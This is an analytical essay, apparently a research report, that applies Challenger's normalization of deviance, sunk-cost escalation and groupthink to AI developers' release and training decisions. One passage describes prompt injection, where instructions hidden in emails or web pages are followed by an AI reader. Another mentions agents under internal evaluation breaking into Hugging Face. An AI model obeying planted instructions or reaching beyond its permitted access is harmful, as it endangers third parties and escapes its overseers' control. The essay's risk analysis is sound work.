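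Three months later, a main ring in one of the nozzle joints failed to seal at all. Gas burned 0.171 inches into it, nearly double the supposed maximum, and began to burn the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only to rings that had sealed. He imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until NASA had fixed the problem or found good reason to think it wouldn't recur, but then waived it for each of the next six flights. A member of the Commission suggested that NASA had responded to unexpectedly severe damage by deciding it could tolerate more, and Mulloy agreed. Another member, the astronaut Sally Ride, pointed out that once the calculation had failed for one kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other.

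Thiokol and NASA blamed the April failure on a leak test that had missed a bad seal because its pressure was too low, so they raised the pressure. But high-pressure air also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let hot gas through. As NASA increased the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damaged nozzle seals rose from 12% to 56%, and then to 88%. Both organizations knew about the connection. They accepted more erosion in return for better evidence that the rings were in place, which made sense only if the erosion was harmless.

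Not everyone followed the rules. NASA required its centers to report launch constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle program, and Marshall never reported this one. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the file on seal erosion even though its engineers were still looking for a fix. When asked why he had written the request, one of the engineers answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's records listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, which Mulloy called a clerical error. Despite these lapses, most of the decisions to keep flying went through formal reviews, with charts and signatures.

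The Commission judged managers more harshly than Vaughan did. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, it concluded that managers knew or should have known the joints were dangerous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The record supports Vaughan best for the years up to 1984, when even worried engineers mostly agreed that the shuttle could fly. In July 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, and in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, wrote a memo that began with "HELP!" and described the obstruction the task force faced. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, but by his own account he didn't tell the right people. By then some of the people closest to the work on the seals no longer considered the damage normal, so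 normalization can't fully explain the last six months before the launch.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the Florida launch site might drop to 18°F overnight. In a telephone conference that evening, they recommended that NASA not launch unless the rings were at 53°F or warmer. Cold rubber is stiff, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. The joint had to seal in a fraction of a second. In tests the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

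NASA's managers had some reasonable objections. Gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F, and 53°F was only the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, not a physical limit. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who argued for a delay that night, later told the Rogers Commission that he could see why NASA had questioned that figure. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though neither used a real joint. He also objected to creating a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

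George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but wouldn't go against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

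Lund attributed the decision to a reversed burden of proof, though groupthink, a close-knit group's tendency to seek agreement at the expense of testing its assumptions, may also have contributed. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," which nobody could have done. Feynman later pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals on Challenger's last flight didn't fail, so even a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. An engineer is right to want to stop a launch that has a one-in-eight chance of ending in disaster, even though a prediction that it will fail would probably be wrong.

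The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety or reliability engineer to the conference. Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

### The flights missing from the chart

During the conference, the participants looked at how seal damage varied with temperature, but only for flights that had suffered damage, because they thought the undamaged flights gave no information about the effect of temperature. The worst damage had occurred at 53°F and the next worst at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter. Cherry's *Challenger*, a 1995 statistics handout from the University of Waterloo, shows the incomplete chart beside a complete one, in which every undamaged flight took place at 66°F or above.

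The Commission counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. These figures cover only the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. The Commission also counted one flight as undamaged even though its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. Without that flight, seven of 23 had damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven would have been about 1 in 250.

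NASA had raised the leak-test pressure on these joints before the first cold launch, but that change doesn't by itself explain why cold flights had more damage. Of the 15 flights at the higher pressure in the Commission's table, all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature didn't matter, the chance of this happening would be about 1 in 90. That figure somewhat overstates the case because the line between cold and warm was drawn after seeing the data. Even so, the complete chart would have given Boisjoly the evidence he was unable to produce.

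In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the records of the 23 flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. If those minimums were the actual chances, waiting for 60°F weather would have lowered the chance of disaster by 11 percentage points. Launching that morning would then have made sense only if a delay would have done more than about a ninth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew.

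The estimate relies partly on hindsight. The statisticians used only data from before the accident, but they knew which part had failed and that temperature was the thing to examine. They also had to extend their curve to a temperature 22 degrees below that of any earlier flight. The 13% figure therefore deserves less confidence than the finding that cold made damage more likely, which anyone could have seen by plotting all the flights.

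### What 24 successful flights proved

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights was less persuasive than it sounds. Feynman found that working engineers at NASA and its contractors put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

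If the true failure rate was 1 in 100, the probability of 24 successes in a row was 0.99^24, or about 0.79. If it was the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the probability was almost 1. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.27 in favor of the managers' rate. Someone who gave the two rates equal odds before the first flight should have been about 56% confident in the managers' rate after the 24th. It would have taken about 300 flights without a loss to favor their rate by 20 to 1.

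The record of 24 successes was not enough to rule out a very dangerous shuttle. If the failure rate had been just under 12%, or about one loss in every eight or nine flights, the chance of 24 successes would still have been 5%, the usual statistical cutoff for ruling a rate out.

The managers could have had other grounds for their confidence, such as tests and engineering judgment. In 1989 IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* blamed the accident partly on NASA's resistance to calculating probabilities. NASA's former head of reliability told the magazine, "Statistics don't count for anything." But the record of other rockets didn't support the managers' confidence either. Of almost 2,900 solid-fuel rockets launched, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fair for a mature design and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000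 was probably out of reach.

The manufacturer's engineers put the failure rate of the shuttle's main engines at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. The company that built the engines was much more optimistic than the engineers who oversaw it, as we would expect from the experiments on auditors and litigants. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is much closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 100,000.

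Counting only successes and losses also ignores the most useful evidence. Feynman argued that a substantial danger should show up as near failures long before it destroyed a shuttle, and the burned rings were near failures. NASA and Thiokol didn't see them that way because they thought they understood the erosion and knew its limits. They treated a burned ring as no more likely on a dangerous booster than on a safe one, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1. That would have been reasonable if their theory had kept predicting the damage correctly, but the damage varied from flight to flight for reasons they couldn't explain, and in April 1985 it far exceeded their limit.

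Feynman found the same pattern in the main engines. When engineers discovered cracks in a set of turbine blades after 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the time limit for using such blades. The FAA counted any crack as a failure, but NASA counted only a broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that NASA might be right to treat the cracks as a maintenance problem, since engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken. But he objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough to be safe.

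One difficulty for Vaughan's theory is that investigators look hardest at accepted risks that end in disaster and seldom at the many that don't. All three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and if the seals had held too, few people would have heard of the problems with either. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry examined, from healthcare to oil and gas. But researchers who look for tolerated rule-breaking will probably find some in any large organization. Barkett and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their own cases how often normalization of deviance leads to disaster.

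Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who experiences a near miss. In a study published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to direct an imaginary Mars rover and decide whether to drive it through a dust storm. Participants who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on than the others, although both groups had been given the same odds of failure. In later work, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that a near miss could have the opposite effect if people saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. NASA's engineers had the burned rings, which should have been enough to remind them how close they had come to disaster, but the "safety factor of three" drew attention to how much of the ring was left.

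### Releasing AI models and learning from the results

AI companies have often defended iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching for problems, and fixing them in the next version. The rationale is sound, because millions of users will do things with a model that no test team would think of, and it is better to discover those uses while models are still fairly weak.

In the autumn of 2026, after a senior safety writer resigned from OpenAI, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at the company, wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi reproduced the exchange, Brundage thought the approach may briefly have made sense in the days of GPT-3 but no longer did. He still believed that developers should learn from experience what they can't learn in any other way, but he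 objected to releasing models with flaws the developer already knows about, which speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. He said he should have realized that the term would end up "giving license to sloppiness".

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that he shouldn't regret it, because iterative deployment had been "a massive success". Roon argued that if developers had now learned that it was too dangerous to make models much more powerful, they had learned it because of iterative deployment.

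NASA's experience gives some support to both. Engineers learned from the cold launch of January 1985 about a danger they hadn't fully appreciated, as roon's argument would predict. But NASA kept launching with the same joints and never set a minimum temperature for them, so this knowledge didn't protect anyone. Brundage's distinction between unknown and known flaws also fits. NASA discovered the problem when a ring first burned in 1981, but by late 1985 it learned very little new from another flight with burned rings.

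Roon also gives public releases too much credit for the warnings of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated inside OpenAI, so the company could have learned the same lesson without releasing those models and, with better containment, without harming anyone else. Roon is more convincing about what companies do with such lessons. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can act on bad news even when doing so is expensive.

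Security flaws are a clearer case of a known problem that companies have come to tolerate. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and an AI system that reads the text may follow them. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to these attacks in an essay that Willison quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger argued that companies were letting AI systems take consequential actions based on untrusted text, and sometimes dropping human checks, because "it worked last time". He said they mistook the absence of a successful attack for good security.

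Like the quiet deployment in the earlier example, a year without a successful attack is only weak evidence of safety, because competent attackers may not have tried. The evidence is even weaker if they are waiting until the product handles something worth stealing. A log of thousands of skilled attacks that all failed would be much stronger evidence.

A company can release a vulnerable product without fooling itself, though. It may know about the flaw and judge the product useful enough to justify the risk, at least while the product does little more than summarize email. But the company has normalized the flaw if it later lets the same product make payments and justifies this by the product's good record with email.

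### When a good record is good evidence

Past success is good evidence of future success when the system and its conditions stay the same, when there have been many trials, and when someone would have noticed a failure. If a model has handled 100,000 similar requests without a certain kind of failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of that failure is about 3 in 100,000. A developer can reasonably rely on that record when the same model handles the next thousand similar requests.

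A track record is much weaker evidence of safety if the conditions change. Challenger's boosters had essentially the same joints as those on earlier flights, but no shuttle had launched at a temperature near 31°F. An AI model can likewise stay unchanged for a month but gain new tools, new permissions, or users with more reason to abuse it.

A more capable successor is an even greater change. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its new model will be as safe as the old one, which has a spotless record, and thinks that otherwise the new model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk is then at least 2% (20% of 10%), however long the old model's record is. The developer has to study the new model to find out whether it resembles the old one. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers treat earlier releases as precedent rather than proof, and gather fresh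 evidence of safety for each generation.

Experience with earlier models can still be useful if the developer used it to make predictions. If a company wrote down how each of its last five models would behave and was right each time, it has some reason to trust its forecast for the sixth, because correct forecasts are evidence that it understands its models. It has much less reason if it only knows that none of the five caused a disaster, since that could be luck. NASA did make a prediction about its seals, but when the prediction proved wrong, the agency found an explanation and kept flying.

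The same uncertainty affects how people judge the recent past. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, responding to the same resignation that Brundage had responded to, wrote that safety practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient for the new models. Mowshowitz doubted that the old practices had ever been good enough. Weaker models might not have caused a catastrophe whether the practices were good or bad, so the lack of one in 2025 does little to settle the disagreement.

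## Sunk costs and commitment to a failing course

A sunk cost is money, time or reputation already spent that no later decision can recover. People often treat these costs as a reason to continue, but they stay the same whatever people decide next, so they shouldn't affect the decision. A good safety record is different because it gives an organization at least some reason to believe that it can safely continue.

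In 1981, two US senators used sunk costs to defend the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway while Congress was reviewing the project. One said that ending it after investing $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". The psychologists Arkes and Blumer, who quote him in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), point out that he may have had other motives, but he evidently expected this argument to persuade people.

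Sunk costs are one reason people escalate their commitment to a failing course. Barry Staw's *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981) describes this escalation as a cycle. After a setback, people can often hope to recover their losses by committing more, and if that fails too, they have more to recover.

### Why people persist

Staw's main explanation was self-justification. People who chose a project want to believe they chose well, and want others to believe it too. Stopping would mean admitting a mistake, so they invest more in the hope of being proved right. Public promises add to the pressure, because someone who has told investors that a project will succeed loses face by ending it.

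Other researchers prefer an explanation based on how people feel about losses. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, but each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a manager has lost $10 million and can spend another $1 million for a 5% chance of recovering all of it. The gamble returns $500,000 on average, so it is a bad bet. The manager may take it anyway, because losing an eleventh million hurts much less than losing the first, and declining makes the $10 million loss certain.

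Whether replacing a manager would help depends on which explanation is right. Self-justification should affect only the people who made the original choice, so a new manager would be free of it. But a new manager who sees the old losses as something to win back may take the same bad gamble.

Managers can also continue a failing project without misjudging anything, because continuing may be good for them and bad for the company. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, discuss this conflict when a manager knows more about the project than the company's owners do and the manager's career would suffer if it ended. They also consider closeness to completion, since people become more reluctant to stop as the end approaches.

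### Experiments on good money after bad

In his founding experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw asked 240 business students to divide a company's money between two of its divisions. Some students had made an earlier investment themselves and others hadn't. Staw told some that the investment had gone well and others that it had gone badly. Students put the most money into the earlier investment when they had made it themselves and it had failed.

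Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Keil and colleagues cite two teams who set up very similar conditions and found no escalation. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a failed attempt from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. In the failed attempt, 365 participants put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support. Personal responsibility is probably a less reliable cause of escalation than Staw's experiment suggested.

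Better evidence that sunk costs themselves influence people comes from an experiment in which Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets to a university theater for $15, $13 or $8, assigning the price at random. During the first half of the season, people who had paid $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, while those who had paid $13 and $8 used 3.32 and 3.29. This result is fragile because each group had fewer than 20 people and the differences were significant only on a one-sided test, which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly.

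A questionnaire produced a much larger effect. Participants imagined running a company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 participants, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish the plane. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed building such a plane for $1 million, only 10 of 60 agreed. The comparison is imperfect because a nearly finished plane is more likely to work than a new proposal.

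Arkes and Blumer also asked new participants to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those whose company had already invested said 41% on average, while the others said 34%. Some of this gap may be reasonable, for the same reason. But if part of it is bias, sunk costs can make people underestimate a risk as well as accept it. The experiment couldn't show whether the optimism encouraged the decision to spend or resulted from it.

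Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had paid for two ski trips and could go on only one. Many chose the trip that had cost more, even though they expected to enjoy it less. Students who had just learned about sunk costs did no better, even when their economics professor handed out the questionnaire in class.

By 2012 researchers had proposed many causes of escalation, and *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the results of earlier studies to compare the rival theories. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 results on sunk costs in particular. In decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, which means that the average person with a sunk cost was keener to continue than about 67% of people without one. But results varied widely,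 and most came from imaginary scenarios. Only three of the samples consisted of people who weren't students and knew a lot about economic decisions, so it's hard to say how far the average applies to experienced executives.

Ambiguous early feedback also seems to increase commitment to a failing course. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had participants repeatedly decide how much to spend on marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback on how the product was doing and others received ambiguous feedback. Then everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending. This is worrying because AI developers mostly receive ambiguous feedback about danger, though the result comes from a single laboratory study about money.

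### Software projects and the Shoreham nuclear plant

Keil and colleagues surveyed professionals who audit computer projects and found that between 30% and 40% of projects escalated to some degree. Critch put escalation on his list of biases partly because of this survey. In one case Keil and colleagues describe, California hired Lockheed Martin for $75.5 million to build a child support system by September 1995. The state canceled the project in November 1997, after it had spent $100 million and estimates of the final cost had reached $345 million.

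Of the explanations that Keil and colleagues tested, closeness to completion best distinguished projects that escalated from those that didn't, correctly classifying over 70% of each group. Managers may still have been rational to continue near the end, since finishing often costs little compared with the value of a working system. The auditors considered the escalation unwarranted, but they may have known how the projects turned out.

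The Shoreham nuclear plant shows how the reasons for continuing can change over a long project. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) reports that the Long Island Lighting Company expected to spend $75 million when it announced the plant in 1966. By 1969 the forecast was $261 million, with an opening in May 1975. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that the plant had cost at least $4.2 billion and still hadn't opened. The company eventually put the cost at $5.6 billion, according to an audit by the New York State Comptroller. Consumer prices about quadrupled between 1966 and the end of the project in 1989, so inflation explains little of the increase.

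Ross and Staw found support in this history for what they call a temporal model of escalation. As *Dynamics of Escalation of Commitment* summarizes the model, economic reasons dominate at first and behavioral ones gradually take over. The early decision to build was easy to defend. "This was the future," a former county executive told News 12 for *Power of the People*, recalling how people then saw nuclear power.

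By 1985 the company and its regulators were fighting over who should pay for the plant. The company wanted to bill customers for the full cost, but the state's Public Service Commission ruled that the company had built the plant imprudently and barred it from charging them for $1.35 billion of that cost, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry*. Money that customers may still repay isn't sunk, so managers may have had a sound financial reason to persist that had little to do with whether Long Island needed the plant.

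New York's legislature then created a public authority with the power to buy the company's assets and close Shoreham. Political pressure helped end the project, and the company gave up the plant before it had produced any commercial power. A negotiated agreement with the state let the company leave without bearing the whole loss alone.

Some people in the nuclear industry saw sunk costs as an advantage. Arkes and Blumer quote an executive who said the trick was to start building before opponents noticed, because once the steel and concrete were in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us."

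### What an AI developer has already committed

None of these studies involved a frontier developer, but a company that trains large models makes similar commitments. The computing time used for a finished training run cannot be recovered, whether or not the company releases the model. The cost of a data center is only partly sunk, because its owner can rent it out or sell the chips. Future payments under a long-term computing contract are not sunk, since the company hasn't made them yet, but it may be unable to avoid them.

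Promises can have the same effect even when no money has been spent. Executives who have told investors when a model will be ready, or built the company's public identity around reaching human-level AI first, would lose face by slowing down. A public identity can also encourage slowing down, since a company known for caution would be embarrassed to release a model that its own testers considered dangerous.

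Slowing AI development usually wastes less of an investment than abandoning a half-built power plant does. A developer that pauses a training run can save its progress and resume later, and it can release a finished model after more testing. Sunk costs should therefore weigh less on a decision to pause than on a decision to scrap a model, unless rivals are improving so quickly that the model would be obsolete after the delay. Developers sometimes scrap a model despite its sunk costs, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it.

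### When it makes sense to continue

Continuing a project is often right even if starting it was a mistake. Suppose a company has spent $90 million on a product that will be worth $20 million once finished, and finishing it will take another $10 million. The company should never have started, but it will now gain $10 million by finishing. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a model in which managers appear to be wasting money on failing projects but are not making any error. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects* (Desai and Chulkov) likewise distinguishes rational from irrational escalation in computer projects.

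Ignoring sunk costs can even justify expanding. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity. According to Arkes and Blumer, he realized that making 25% more lamps would add only 2% to his costs, because he had to pay for most of the factory anyway. He made the extra lamps and sold them profitably in Europe.

A developer with a new data center is in much the same position as Edison. It has already paid for the hardware, so its next training run is cheap, and it has a reason to keep training even without a sunk-cost bias. That makes it important to consider the danger of larger models before building the data center.

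To tell sunk-cost bias from good judgment, we can ask whether a newcomer who took over the company today would make the same choice. The newcomer would inherit everything the company has, including its partly trained model, data centers and contracts, but would have no past decisions to defend.

Suppose a developer has spent $2 billion on a training run when a test suggests the model may be dangerous. Finishing the run would take another $500 million of computing, $300 million of which the developer owes under a contract it can't cancel. If it stops, it avoids the other $200 million and earns $100 million by renting out the computing it has to pay for. Stopping therefore leaves it $300 million better off than finishing, before counting the model's earnings or the harm it might cause. The finished model will earn $1.5 billion if it is safe, but if it is dangerous it will earn nothing and cause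 $8 billion of harm.

The threshold from the earlier decision rule tells us when to stop. If the model is safe, stopping gives up $1.5 billion and saves $0.3 billion, so *C* is $1.2 billion. If it is dangerous, continuing wastes $0.3 billion and causes $8 billion of harm, so *L* is $8.3 billion. The threshold is

1.2 / (1.2 + 8.3) ≈ 12.6%

A newcomer would finish the run if the chance of danger were 10% and stop if it were 20%. They would leave the $2 billion out of the calculation because it can't be recovered either way.

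Now suppose a manager counts the $2 billion as a loss only if the run stops. This raises *C* to $3.2 billion and lowers *L* to $6.3 billion, so the threshold rises to about 34%. If the chance of danger is between 13% and 34%, the manager will continue, whereas a newcomer would stop.

Apart from the rent, the $300 million that the developer owes shouldn't affect the decision either, because the developer has to pay it whether or not it stops. But if it could pay only by releasing the model, stopping might bankrupt it, and a newcomer would count that future cost too. A company can therefore pass the newcomer test without having behaved responsibly. It may be unable to afford to stop because it signed contracts that it can pay for only if every model comes out on time.

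The test also depends on who estimates the danger. Suppose an independent reviewer would put it at 15%, but the team that built the model has come to believe it is 10%. Using its own estimate, the team will correctly calculate that it should finish the run, without anyone mentioning the $2 billion. The newcomer therefore has to reassess the evidence as well as redo the arithmetic.

### Letting someone else decide

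Bank loans provide some of the best evidence on whether a new decision-maker helps an organization acknowledge a failing commitment. When a borrower struggles to repay, a bank can set money aside for the expected loss and eventually write off the loan, but doing so exposes the original lending as a mistake. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted both larger provisions for losses and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs didn't predict turnover, which is evidence against the explanation that banks were replacing managers whose bad loans had already come to light.

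Poor performance could still have caused both the departures and the write-offs. Sarkar addressed this problem in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age. Their successors also set aside more money for bad loans and lent less. Share prices fell afterwards, perhaps because investors learned how bad the loans were or thought the new executives were too cautious.

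New executives may be more willing to abandon a failing course because their incentives differ, rather than because they see the problem more clearly. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) examines a period after the global financial crisis when a regulator let banks restructure troubled loans without classifying them as bad. A retirement rule caused 11 of 27 government-controlled banks to change chief executives during the crisis. *Lending in a crisis*, a summary of research on this policy from the business school ISB, explains that existing chief executives could protect their reputations by propping up insolvent borrowers. Their successors, who would have to answer for any later defaults, had more reason to cut off credit.

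An AI developer could copy this arrangement by having someone other than a model's original sponsor decide whether to continue training or release it. The new decision-maker would need to be answerable for any later harm but free of blame for the money already spent. This would offer only partial protection. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar project as belonging to another company, 37 of 58 participants still wanted to finish it, compared with 41 of 48 when participants imagined being in charge.

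Replacing the person in charge can also mean losing what that person knows. Drexler and Schoar found in *Do Relationships Matter* that when loan officers went on leave, their borrowers were less likely to get new loans and more likely to miss payments. These effects were smaller when the bank expected the absence, and they also depended on whether the departing officer had a reason to pass on information. A developer that plans the handover could keep the original team available to explain the model's odd results but leave the decision to someone else.

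## Groupthink and shared denial

Putting a new person in charge does little good if everyone around them shares the same mistaken view. Groupthink is the best-known explanation of how a group comes to share such a view. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed it in the early 1970s to explain why capable advisers had persuaded themselves to support disastrous policies, such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

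Janis thought that hard decisions are stressful, and that members of a close-knit group relieve the stress by agreeing with one another instead of examining the choice. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research, Esser (1998) reports that Janis first named four conditions that make this likely: the group is cohesive, it hears little outside opinion, its leader pushes a favored solution, and it has no methodical way of comparing options. Janis later added three more: the members think alike, they face a stressful outside threat, and their self-esteem is low.

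He listed eight symptoms. The group feels invulnerable and takes its own morality for granted. Its members explain away warnings together and hold stereotyped views of their opponents. They put pressure on anyone who disagrees, keep their own doubts to themselves, and mistake the resulting silence for unanimity. Some act as "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

Janis predicted that groupthink would lead to seven defects in a group's decisions. The group considers too few options, doesn't think through its objectives, overlooks the risks of its favored plan, and never reconsiders the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information and reads what it finds selectively. It also makes no contingency plans, which an article in The Psychologist attributes to the members' strong confidence that things will turn out well.

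### How the theory has fared

Esser found only eleven laboratory studies of groupthink in 25 years of published research, and they gave little evidence that cohesion, the condition Janis considered most important, contributes to it. Making groups more cohesive, for example by putting friends together or telling members that their personalities matched, made little difference. In Leana's experiment, members of the less cohesive groups held back more of what they knew. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine studies and found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are bound by personal liking rather than commitment to the task.

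Directive leaders did more damage. In several experiments, groups whose leaders pushed their own solution mentioned fewer facts or proposed fewer alternatives. Leana found that such groups tended to accept the leader's choice, though their members privately agreed with it less.

More evidence won't help people who go along with a leader against their own judgment, because they haven't misread the evidence. McCauley reexamined Janis's cases and concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War, people had agreed in public without being convinced, while in the others they had come to believe what the group believed.

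The case studies have a more serious weakness, which they share with studies of normalization of deviance. Janis and his followers mostly chose decisions that had ended badly, then looked for symptoms of groupthink in accounts by people who knew the outcome. In a study that partly avoids this problem, Herek, Janis and Huth scored how American presidents and their advisers had handled 19 international crises, and found that decisions with more of the seven defects had worse outcomes. This suggests that careless decisions turn out worse, but it doesn't show that a desire for agreement makes groups careless.

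Analysts also disagree about whether particular decisions involved groupthink. One found all eight symptoms in the decision to launch the failed rescue of American hostages in Iran. Tetlock and colleagues, who used a more systematic method, found that the same decision didn't fit the pattern. Questionnaires haven't settled such disputes. One asked five questions about each symptom, but people's answers to the five were so inconsistent that the questions probably weren't measuring the same thing.

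Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject groupthink theory, and progress since then has been slow. In 2011, Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* reported that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables. The finding about directive leaders has the best support, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the theory.

### Was the Challenger launch groupthink?

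In 1991, Moorhead, Ference and Neck argued that the decision to launch Challenger was a case of groupthink. Working from the Rogers Commission's report, they found three of Janis's conditions for groupthink (cohesion, insulation and a leader who promoted a favored solution), all eight symptoms and five of the seven decision-making defects. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* gives examples of the symptoms that social scientists saw. NASA was overconfident because it had never lost an astronaut in flight, and the engineers who gave the warning worked for another company, which made it easier to stereotype them as outsiders.

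Esser and a colleague tried to make such readings less subjective by marking 88 statements in the Commission's report as evidence for or against some element of groupthink. They found about twice as many for as against. But when Esser analyzed the launch again in 1995, he found only five of the eight symptoms. He did not find feelings of invulnerability, belief in the group's morality or stereotyping, although Moorhead and his coauthors had found all three in the same report.

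The Commission's report is a skewed sample of the evidence. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan notes that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch. The Commission took testimony from the seven who had opposed launching, but from none of those who had favored it. A count of statements in the report therefore partly reflects whom the investigators chose to call.

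Vaughan's reconstruction gives little support to groupthink as an explanation. The teleconference involved 34 people in three places, not a close-knit group in a closed room. They followed NASA's procedures, and their discussion was "heated and adversarial", which is unlike people who value harmony above all. The engineers who opposed this launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay, so they knew that objections could succeed. Vaughan concluded that the participants were conforming to the priorities of their organizations and their profession.

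Some of her evidence supports Janis's theory more than her conclusion does. A NASA manager told her that managers and engineers thought alike because they had all trained as engineers, and similarity of outlook is one of Janis's conditions for groupthink. The distance between the sites also helped create a false impression of agreement. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains that when Thiokol's managers withdrew and reversed their company's advice, people elsewhere didn't know they had done so without seeking a consensus among their engineers.

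But those engineers still thought the launch was dangerous, so groupthink can at most describe how their managers came to override them. It explains the earlier flights even less well, since the engineers had sincerely accepted those. Vaughan's theory explains the dissenters less well. Boisjoly, the only one of her interviewees to object to the draft of her book, told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

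### Why denial can be contagious

Janis's theory explains why people keep quiet better than it explains why sensible people come to share a false belief. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) addresses the second question with an economic model in which nobody pressures dissenters or copies anyone else's judgment.

In the model, each member of a group decides whether to work on a shared project. Working lowers that member's own payoff by *k*. If everyone works, the project brings each member *G* when its prospects are good and *B* when they are bad. *B* is lower than *G* and may be negative, in which case the work does harm. A share *a* of what the project brings each member depends on their own work, and the remaining 1 − *a* depends on the average work of everyone else.

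They all receive the same news about the project before deciding. If the news is bad, each of them can accept it and stop working, or deny it and carry on. They also feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome. Bénabou gives these feelings a weight *s*, so someone who expects a payoff of 10 enjoys 10 × *s* of hope.

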